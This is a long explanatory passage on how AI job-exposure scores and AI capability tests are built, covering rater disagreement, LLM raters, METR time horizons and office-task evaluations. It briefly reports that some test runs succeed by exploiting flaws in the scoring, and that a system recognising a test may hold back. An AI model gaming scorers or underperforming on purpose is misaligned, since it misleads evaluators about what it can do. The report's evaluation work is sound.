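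On average, two coders' scores for the same task were 23.8 points apart, and the correlation between them was 0.52. Some coders also gave higher scores overall, with coders' averages ranging from 55.5 to 74.3. When Gan sorted the scores into three bands (judging, mixed and producing), two coders' scores fell in the same band for only 58% of tasks. To rate exposure, a rater has to understand the task and also guess how well a model would handle it, so disagreement could easily be as large.

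Averaging several raters helps a lot. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between tasks and not from who did the scoring. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In Gan's audit, r was 0.48, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of four coders' ratings has a reliability of 0.79. Reaching 0.90 would take about ten coders. But adding coders can't make up for their lack of experience, since none of them has done the job.

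### The OECD's exam questions

Exam questions are much more precise than one-line task descriptions. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes how the OECD asked 11 computer scientists in 2021 whether AI could answer each of 113 questions from a test for adults. Fifty-seven questions tested literacy, with texts such as job postings and emails, and 56 tested numeracy. People in 39 countries and economies had already answered the same questions, so the OECD had a strong human baseline.

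The experts rated each question 0% (a confident no), 25%, 50% ("maybe"), 75% or 100% (a confident yes), or said that they didn't know. They were instructed to suppose that a research team had one year and $1 million to adapt current techniques to the test, rather than to rate an existing product.

To combine the answers, the OECD counted 0% and 25% as no, counted 75% and 100% as yes, and dropped the rest. AI got credit for a question if more than half of the remaining votes were yes. Its overall score was the share of questions it "passed" in this way, leaving out those without a majority. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* gives the results:

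| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |

The numeracy result includes ratings from four specialists in mathematical reasoning, whom the OECD added in 2022 because the original experts disagreed so much. With 13 valid votes, a 62% majority is only eight against five. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* also reports results under a stricter rule that required two-thirds of the votes. 48 of the 57 literacy questions met it, but only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions did, and every numeracy question received both a confident yes and a confident no. Five experts gave AI average numeracy ratings of 20% or less and four gave it 80% or more, so the combined score of 66% matches neither group's ratings.

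Most of the split came from the instructions, which experts interpreted differently. One question showed a salesperson's mileage log and asked for the travel expenses due for the last trip, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Some experts argued that a system could learn to read such tables from enough similar examples, and gave high ratings. Others gave low ratings because they were thinking of a single system that had to handle this question and all the graphs, maps and pictures elsewhere in the test. Both groups seemed to agree that a collection of narrow programs could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

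The OECD tried to fix this by giving the four specialists more information about the test and asking them to describe one system for the whole test before they rated anything. They still disagreed, this time about the year of preparation. Some counted the progress they expected the field to make during that year, while others rated the techniques as they stood. Discussion didn't produce agreement either. The original 11 experts met online for four hours to go over their differences, and none of them changed a rating afterwards.

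Ratings this unstable are a poor way to track progress. In a 2016 pilot of the same exercise, experts put AI's literacy score at 55%, and the later rise to 80% fits the improvement in language models over that period. But the numeracy score fell between 2016 and 2021, which the OECD itself calls implausible.

The experts also predicted that AI would be able to solve both tests in full by 2026. The early direct tests used similar questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. Both models beat the average student in reading and science. The experts were right that AI was better at reading than at mathematics. The 66% they gave AI for numeracy looks too high beside GPT-4's 40%, but the questions were different,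 and the experts had assumed a system with a year of special preparation.

By 2026 the mathematics was no longer an obstacle, since AI was solving nearly all of FrontierMath, which is far harder than working out travel expenses. The pictures are a better test of the forecast. In the pilot, the experts gave their lowest rating to a question about counting bottles in a photograph, because the packaging hid many of them. Most adults find this question easy. *PISA-Bench* (2025) lets researchers test models that process both text and images on 122 PISA questions with their pictures.

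### Time saved is not ability

An exposure label records whether AI could save a worker time, though readers often take it as a statement about what AI can do. The rubric marks an allergist's task of prescribing medication as exposed with added software, with the caveat that a human still has to make the final decision. A task can therefore be labeled exposed even if AI can't do it safely on its own. Raters are also instructed to mark any task that requires a high degree of human interaction as not exposed, however capable the AI might be.

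Raters also found it hard to separate a model's ability from social custom. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks such as negotiation, where a model could help only if several people changed their habits, and tasks such as counselling, where rules or norms call for human judgment or empathy. A label of "not exposed" for such tasks may reflect an opinion about what people will accept.

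Splitting jobs into tasks creates a further problem, because a list may leave out skills that nobody thinks to write down. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if task lists misrepresent how people work, most of their analysis fails.

### Desk jobs and exposed jobs

Exposure scores may also be weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, compared three well-known scores across 773 occupations with an index of the cognitive ability each job requires. The correlation was 0.70 for the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores and 0.85 for a score built from people's ratings of how closely AI applications relate to human abilities. A score based on patent text was almost unrelated to cognitive content (0.13) and to the other two scores.

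Exposure scores should correlate somewhat with cognitive content, since language models can do cognitive work but not manual work. A correlation of 0.70 also means that cognitive content accounts for only about half of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores (0.70² = 0.49). But the correlation becomes a problem when economists use the scores to look for the effects of AI. Jobs with high exposure tend to pay more, but Rai found the reverse after controlling for cognitive content.

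Remote work causes similar confusion. Gan cites Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. When they included both AI exposure and remote work in an analysis of hiring, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect of remote work remained. A fall in hiring for "exposed" jobs can therefore have little to do with AI.

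The patent-based score avoids the overlap with cognitive content, but this doesn't make it a better measure of AI exposure. Rai points out that the score's validity is untested.

### Old scores in new policy

The 2023 scores reflect the technology of their time. The rubric had raters assume that the model could handle only about 2,000 words of text and knew no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. It also treated the ability to read images as an extra. Current models have none of these limits. If all eight software-dependent tasks in the 20-task occupation became directly exposed, its β would rise from 0.45 to 0.65 without any change in the job.

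GPT-4's exposure scores from early 2023 are probably still a fair guide to which office jobs are more exposed than others, but they are a bad guide to how much AI can now do in any of them. Gan had a 2026 language model judge which O*NET tasks a leading system could do to a professional standard. Among white-collar occupations, the results correlated 0.80 with the GPT-4 scores, though language models produced both sets and may share a bias.

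Policy studies still use the 2023 scores. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) traced them through later work by universities, AI companies, research organisations and governments, and found that the original paper's warnings were often lost. One 2026 study of career pathways uses the scores only indirectly, through two other papers, so its readers are two steps away from the raters and their instructions.

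Researchers have also applied the scores to countries whose jobs O*NET does not describe. Those in Denmark had to match American occupations to international categories, and could study only the occupations that matched cleanly. O*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people, often in poorer countries, who prepare the material that AI systems learn from.

Policymakers usually want to know who will need help, but exposure is a weak guide to that. Lund and colleagues describe work by Manning and others, who combined exposure with workers' savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move, and found that highly exposed workers were better placed than average to cope with losing a job. The groups most at risk were smaller and had high exposure but few resources, and ranking workers by exposure alone would not identify them. Frank and colleagues (2025) found that no single exposure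 score predicted the risk of unemployment well, and some scores pointed in opposite directions. A weighted combination of several scores did substantially better.

Shao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,500 workers what they wanted from AI across 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and compared the answers with assessments of what AI could do. Workers did not want to hand over some of the tasks that AI could handle. An exposure score counts those tasks the same as those workers would gladly give up.

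## Using language models as the raters

Rating all 19,265 O*NET tasks by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about eight full working weeks, and the work would have to be redone whenever AI improves or the rubric changes. Eloundou and colleagues therefore had people rate the broader work activities and some of the tasks, while an early version of GPT-4 rated every task. Language models have since made it practical to repeat the ratings many times. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used seven models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to collect about 263,000 ratings, which would take a person about two years at one a minute.

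A prompt can also easily include the occupation, which the human raters usually didn't know. The occupation matters for a task like drafting correspondence, which is mostly routine for a legal secretary and often delicate for a chief executive.

### From prompt to score

The researcher writes a prompt that contains the rubric, the occupation, the task and usually some examples. The model returns a rating, and a program turns the ratings into numbers and averages them across each occupation's tasks.

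GPT-4 gave each task a single label. Henseke and colleagues instead had their nine models estimate the probability of each label, because a broad activity such as problem solving includes parts that AI can speed up and parts that it can't. Suppose a model gives a task a 30% chance of no exposure, 50% of direct exposure and 20% of exposure with added software. If exposure with added software counts half, the task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the model had to give a single label, it would presumably give direct exposure, and the task would score 1.

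Single labels are less stable than probability-based ratings because a slight change in a borderline judgment can move a task's score by half a point or more. When Henseke and colleagues tried the original one-label rubric, the results matched the same model's probability-based ratings only loosely (0.57, where 1 is a perfect match) and were slightly worse at predicting which workers said they used AI.

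### How well GPT-4 matched people

After correction for chance, GPT-4's labels matched people's only weakly for direct exposure, but fairly well when tasks that need added software also counted in full as exposed. Some of the mismatch came from GPT-4's sensitivity to wording. When Eloundou and colleagues reworded the rubric, which had three labels, GPT-4 changed its label for 24% of tasks. By comparison, its labels differed from people's on about a third of tasks.

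The published agreement between GPT-4 and human raters probably also overstates how well the model matches people's judgment. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's prompt to increase its agreement with a sample of labels they had written themselves. They disclosed this, and it is a sensible way to get a model to apply a rubric as intended. But they also supplied some of the human labels in the comparison, so the result partly measures how well the tuning worked. A fairer test would use labels from people who had no part in the tuning.

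Eloundou and colleagues presented the human ratings as their main results and warned against treating either those or GPT-4's ratings as the truth. Later researchers have often used GPT-4's ratings anyway. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November study of working conditions, uses only GPT-4's, though it warns that the score is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

### The same rubric with different models

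Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and the same list of O*NET tasks. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model.

Ratings of individual jobs varied a lot between models. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, published by Yin's own university, Northwestern, reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. One model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%. Yin says that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate", so they also disagreed about which jobs were more exposed than others.

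The choice of model can change an economic finding. Yin and colleagues used each model's scores to compare how employment had changed in more and less exposed jobs. In individual-level data, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. In county-level data, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative estimate, which would have led an economist to report that AI exposure was reducing employment, while another's gave a positive estimate that was not significant.

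*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, misstates two of these results. It says that exposure predicted employment gains under one of the models, which overstates an insignificant estimate. It also describes the range from 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with high exposure, when it is the range of average exposure.

A gap in averages that large limits how often two raters can agree. Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater give yes-or-no labels to 100 tasks. The lenient one marks 51 as exposed and the strict one marks 14. They agree most often if all 14 are among the 51:

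- both say yes to 14 tasks
- both say no to 49 tasks
- they disagree about the other 37

The two raters can agree on at most 63 tasks, even though the strict rater has picked the clearest cases from the lenient rater's list. The real study used three labels, so its agreement rate could be higher than 63%. But low agreement can come from differences in strictness as well as differences about which tasks are exposed.

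### High correlation, different levels

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, got much more consistent ratings from a different index. They wanted to know how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives a reward for doing it well. The rater first decides whether the task needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores 0. Otherwise the rater gives it 1 to 10 on eight scales, such as how easily someone can verify the result and how cheaply software can simulate the setting. The index rescales the average of the eight, S, to run from 0 to 100:

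index = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

An average of 6.4, for example, gives an index of 60.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 each rated nearly 18,000 tasks this way. Their scores for individual tasks correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, and Gemini's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those from each of the other two models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink conclude that the index is highly robust to the choice of model.

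The design probably explains much of the improvement over Yin and colleagues' results. Averaging eight ten-point scales lets small disagreements cancel out, whereas one small disagreement can change a single label. The question about physical work also helps. The models gave the same answer to it for about 94% of tasks, and Gemini gave 44% of tasks a score of 0. Some of the correlation must therefore come from the models agreeing that tasks such as washing dishes require physical work.

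That kind of agreement can hide disagreement about office work. Across all tasks, the index's occupation scores correlated at 0.91 with Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 scores and 0.85 with their human scores. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that don't need a body, the correlations fell to 0.38 and −0.10. Some divergence is expected, since a task that AI speeds up today may be hard to train on. But most arguments about language models concern desk jobs, and a correlation across the whole economy is weak evidence of agreement about those.

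Two raters' scores can be perfectly correlated and still differ in level. Suppose one rater scores five jobs at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, and another scores each job 0.2 lower. The correlation is 1, because it depends only on whether the scores rise and fall together, but the first rater puts three jobs above 0.5 and the second puts only one there. In the reinforcement-learning study the gap was small. GLM-5.3 averaged 33.1 and the other two models averaged about 29.

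Henseke and colleagues found a bigger gap in average exposure, which ran from 0.29 to 0.46 across their nine models, even though the correlations between the models' rankings ran from 0.74 to 0.92. That gap helps explain why the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 varied so much from model to model. Changing the rubric's cut-off has a similar effect. When they required AI to save half of the time on a task instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the ranking hardly changed.

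Whether this matters depends on the decision. A government with enough money to retrain workers in the most exposed tenth of jobs needs only a ranking. One that promises help to workers in every job scored above 0.5 needs the scores themselves to be accurate, as does anyone who wants to know how much AI can do. Henseke and colleagues use only ranks in their analysis, which is wise, but it means they can't answer how much AI can do.

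### Why the raters may be wrong

A model's beliefs about AI come largely from text written before its release, much of it about older systems. Mouchel and colleagues also used fairly small models to judge what much larger ones could do, which they suspect made the ratings conservative.

Henseke and colleagues found that newer models did not generally give higher exposure ratings than older ones. Average exposure fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while among OpenAI's models it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. AI became far more capable over the same period, which should generally have raised the ratings, so they are a poor way to track its progress.

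Wording and other incidental choices also affect the ratings. Henseke and colleagues changed one thing at a time and measured the reliability of a single rating, meaning how well it reproduced the ranking of tasks:

| What changed | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random variation between runs, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Version of the model, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
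| Company | 0.756 |
| Version of the model, within Google | 0.745 |

Running the same model again is a weak check because it leaves out the larger sources of variation. Comparing the latest models from several companies isn't enough either, since replacing one version of Gemini with another changed the ranking about as much as switching companies did.

Combining ratings from more models raises their reliability. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), fourteen models rated tasks from Chinese job advertisements. A single model's exposure ratings had a reliability of 0.81, while the consensus of all fourteen reached at least 0.95 on everything they rated. Averaging the ratings of Henseke and colleagues' nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96.

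Averaging the ratings of several language models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose a task's true score is 0.40, and every model has learned from the same articles exaggerating AI's abilities to rate it 0.15 too high. Their individual errors tend to cancel, but the average is still about 0.55, and adding more models only makes that wrong answer look more certain. Models learn from overlapping text, which probably includes the public debate about which jobs AI will affect, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent raters.

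Henseke and colleagues' index correlates as well with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings (0.76) as with GPT-4's (0.75), which is some evidence that it reflects more than a bias shared by language models. The evidence is weak, though, because people who rate AI exposure may well have read the same articles as the models.

Yin and colleagues have a more basic objection, which Northwestern University quotes: "The approach is circular." If a model misjudges whether AI can do a task, it will mislabel that task. They add that researchers can't update old scores just by running the old rubric through a new model, because the change in scores would reflect both progress in AI and the new rater's biases.

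### Three proposed repairs

Henseke and colleagues address this by running every analysis once per model and reporting all the results. The choice of model hardly affected the pay results. Under all nine sets of ratings, pay in more exposed British occupations has fallen by about 2% relative to pay in less exposed ones since 2022. The decline began before ChatGPT's release, and the study doesn't attribute it to AI.

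All nine sets of ratings showed job postings falling in more exposed occupations after 2022. Once the analysis allowed for remote work, seven showed a statistically significant rise and two a small fall. Disagreement between the models then accounted for 98% of the variance around the combined estimate. A researcher who used only one model could have published a confident finding without knowing that another model's ratings would not have supported it. Anyone who uses model ratings should compare several models, but this can't reveal an error that all of them share.

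Another approach is to give the model evidence to read. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, supplied news reports and research abstracts about current AI, along with survey data on working conditions. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed more than 20% of the labels without this material, but less than 1.6% with it.

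Stable labels can still be wrong, so five people compared 200 pairs of labels where the two methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases. But the five were authors and members of their research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa = 0.36). By November the same three researchers were more cautious, and in *Who Counts as Exposed?* they say they don't treat their comparisons of this kind as evidence because they had hand-picked the items.

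In the November study, adding evidence, working conditions and step-by-step instructions to the prompt lowered average exposure from 0.47 to 0.31. The number of American workers in jobs with exposure above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million, but the ranking of tasks did not clearly improve. News coverage describes AI in offices much more often than in physical work, so a low score may only mean that journalists haven't written about the task.

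*Who Counts as Exposed?* is mainly an attempt at a third repair, an open index that anyone can inspect and run again. Its models are free to download, and the researchers can recalculate the headline figures under different assumptions. The most important assumption is how much credit to give tasks that need software nobody has built yet. These are the numbers of American workers in jobs above 0.5:

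| Credit for tasks that need added software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models with added material |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The newer index finds more exposure than GPT-4 did if unbuilt software is given no weight, and much less if it is given full weight. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data can't determine the right weight, because it depends on the index's purpose. Publishing the whole table lets readers see how much of a headline result comes from that choice.

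### Usage is not performance

Records of what people use AI for provide an outside check on the models' ratings. In Henseke and colleagues' data, tasks with higher exposure ratings also accounted for more of people's conversations with Claude. Among tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in 2023, Mouchel and colleagues measured how often a task with recorded Claude use scored higher than one without. This happened 54% of the time with GPT-4's scores, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 64% to 67% of the time with the seven models' scores. The ratings therefore contain some information about where people find AI useful.

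Anthropic's usage measure, which Mouchel and colleagues used, counts a task as used only if GPT-4's 2023 ratings had marked it as exposed, so the check partly depends on the scores it is supposed to test. When they weighted their seven models to fit the usage records, the model with the lowest scores received half of the weight because more than 90% of tasks showed no use.

Usage records also depend on who the users are. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same employment analysis on usage data from different platforms, and the estimate changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from one company's consumer and business products gave estimates with opposite signs.

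A record of use doesn't show that the AI did the task well. People ask AI for help with work it does badly, and many never try it on work it could do. None of the three repairs solves this problem, because they all produce better-documented opinions rather than measurements of performance. Mouchel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the project has validated their labels, and they propose asking people with experience in the occupations to label a random sample of disputed tasks. That would be worth doing, but it would still produce ratings.

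Once a rubric defines exposure, much of the rating is a matter of fact, though Mouchel and colleagues doubt that true exposure labels exist because exposure depends on so many choices of definition. Court reporters scored 0.96 for exposure under GPT-4's ratings and 0.21 under the version of the new index fitted to Claude usage. Someone could find out which score is closer by timing court reporters with and without an AI system and counting the errors in the transcripts.

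## Testing systems on the tasks themselves

The best-known direct tests of AI systems are METR's, which cover software work. METR publishes its methods and data, so outsiders have been able to check how it gets its numbers and judge how far to trust them.

### From a set of tasks to a table of results

The testers first choose the tasks. METR's main set until November 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with complete instructions, and a program can score the answer. These requirements make it easy to repeat the test with every new model, but they exclude work that depends on colleagues, on long familiarity with a project or on somebody's opinion of the result.

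METR then measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, usually gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as possible, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. METR combines the times from successful attempts using a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

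For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement of how long people take, often because too few succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate. Even this test therefore depends partly on expert judgment. In a research note, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of about three for a single timed attempt.

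The people who do the tasks are also new to them, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour task" much sooner.

METR then begins elicitation by connecting the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. The testers try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. They run the real test on a separate set of tasks so that they can't tailor their adjustments to the test tasks.

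In the real test, METR has the model attempt each task about six times. Some runs succeed only because the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. Programs and language models flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

Repeated runs also help distinguish tasks a system completes reliably from those it completes only sometimes. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas METR's usual curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Running a failed task again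 will therefore probably not help.

### Deriving a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to turn all these results into one number that people can picture. AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon.

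Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, and even odds lie exactly halfway between on a logarithmic scale. Halfway between 1 hour and 16 hours on the same scale is 4 hours, since 4 is four times 1 and 16 is four times 4. The time horizon is therefore four hours. Making the task 16 times longer also divided the odds by 16, which means that β is 1. The formula then simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + t/4), and gives these predictions:

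| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A system with a four-hour time horizon is thus 99% reliable only on tasks of two or three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

A real fit uses all the tasks at once to find the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's curve had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

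A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the figure does not mean, as readers often assume, that the AI can work alone for 12 hours.

### METR's November 2026 update

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. About a year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, roughly 14 times as long. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

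AI models did worse on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Neither task offers quick feedback. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, but nobody can find out in a few minutes whether a new test was worth designing. Models are also harder to train on such work, because training needs a clear signal of success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that the same speedup may not have happened on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Models are improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks too, but a long time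 horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well a model does on the hard-to-score ones.

### A flatter curve for office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing, tested AI on a much wider range of jobs. They started with O*NET tasks and had GPT-4 discard those on which a language model would save less than 10% of the time. They wrote two realistic examples of each remaining task and gave each example to five of more than 40 models. People with experience of the work rated every answer from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would find it minimally sufficient without edits.

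The July 2026 version of the study covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 of these evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The March version, which had about half as many tasks and 17,000 evaluations, reported a rise from about 50% to 65%, but for tasks of three to four hours, so the two headline results are not directly comparable. In March the researchers expected average success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 if the trend continued, and in July they expected 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

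In both versions, success hardly depends on how long a task takes. In the March data, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60% to about 52%. If the curve were as steep as METR's for Opus 4.6, the same change would lower it from 60% to about 27%.

The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. In a long software task, each step often depends on the previous one, so a single early mistake can ruin the result. Mertens and colleagues show mathematically how a long chain of dependent steps could produce a steep curve. An office task may take a person all day simply because there is a lot to read and write, which isn't very difficult for a language model. The slopes varied between fields. Success clearly fell with task length in about a quarter of them, and in the rest the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

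The method may also flatten the curve. METR timed people on most of its tasks, while Mertens and colleagues asked their evaluators how long each task takes. If those estimates are inaccurate, some short tasks are counted as long and some long tasks as short, which blurs any real difference between them. The evaluators also judged written answers, whereas METR's scoring programs check whether the task succeeded.

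A time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. With the March slope, the 50% horizon grows tenfold when the success rate on tasks of a given length rises by less than eight percentage points. The same growth requires a rise from 50% to 80% with the Opus 4.6 slope. The March version estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months, very close to METR's 3.6, but comparing only the doubling times would miss that success in the office data rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

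### Legal work and repair work

Mertens and colleagues' results can also be compared with exposure ratings, because GPT-4's screening was itself a rating of that kind, with a lower bar than the 50% time saving that Eloundou and colleagues used. The March version gives both figures by field:

| | Tasks that passed GPT-4's screening | Success rate on the tasks tested |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 85% | 47% |
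| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 73% |

Legal work had one of the highest shares of tasks that GPT-4 rated as likely to benefit from AI, but the lowest success rate of any field. Repair work had one of the lowest shares and the highest success rate. Ratings of where AI could save time are therefore a bad guide to how often its work will be good enough.

This doesn't mean that AI is better at repairing machines than at law. The study tested only text-based tasks that passed GPT-4's screening, which in repair work presumably means tasks like writing up a fault or ordering parts. If every discarded task counted as a failure, the success rates would be about 40% for legal work (0.85 × 0.47) and 21% for repair work (0.29 × 0.73), reversing the order. Each field also had different evaluators, and lawyers may be harder to please. The averages include small and old models, so they understate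 how well today's best systems would do in both fields.

### When a test makes a system look too weak

Weak elicitation can have a simple technical cause, such as a scaffold that lacks a tool the task requires, or a limit on output that stops the system before it finishes. Unless someone reads the records of the runs, these failures look the same as a lack of ability. METR checks whether each model had a large enough budget, and often has to restart runs because the testing software or the task has broken.

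Models can perform much worse when they cannot reason before answering. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Leading models reach many hours on METR's tasks when they can reason and use tools. The tasks were different, so reasoning does not account for the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the no-reasoning figure would badly underestimate what such a model can do in normal use.

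A system may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. If it holds back, its score will be too low.

### When a test makes a system look too strong

If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. One check is to compare results on public and private questions. About 15% of METR's 228 tasks were public, and leaving them out made little difference for most models. For Opus 4.6, however, it reduced the time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

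Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning problems in which the system has to optimise something, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. The tasks probably hadn't leaked into the model's training data, although the difference looks like a sign of that. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. The more general problem is that a few tasks could change the result by 40%.

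Tests can also overstate a system's ability because their tasks are tidier than real work. METR's tasks have complete instructions and clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from another index of AI ability, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to apply a horizon from tidy tasks to everyday research.

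A demonstration can make an unreliable system look capable if the developer publishes only the best of several runs. If a system succeeds on 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

A system with a high average score can still be unreliable over repeated tries, because small error rates compound. If it has an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it has only an 86% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The single-try score is what matters to a user who checks every answer, but a company that wants to run the system unsupervised needs to know how consistent it is.

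### When a test runs out of room

By September 2026, according to Todd, AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath. While most of the problems were still unsolved, the test could distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. Now even a much better model can gain at most six percentage points, and some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions. Evaluators call such a test saturated. It still shows the minimum a system can do, but no longer shows where the system's ability ends.

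A time horizon estimate becomes imprecise when a system solves most of a test. GPT-6 Astra solved so many of the tasks without written reasoning that the researchers could confidently place its horizon only between 8 minutes and an hour. METR had the same problem with its older tasks, none of which was longer than 30 hours. If a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

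Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but calibrating them takes a lot of specialist time. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours, and some of those specialists would fail.

### What survives the statistical criticism

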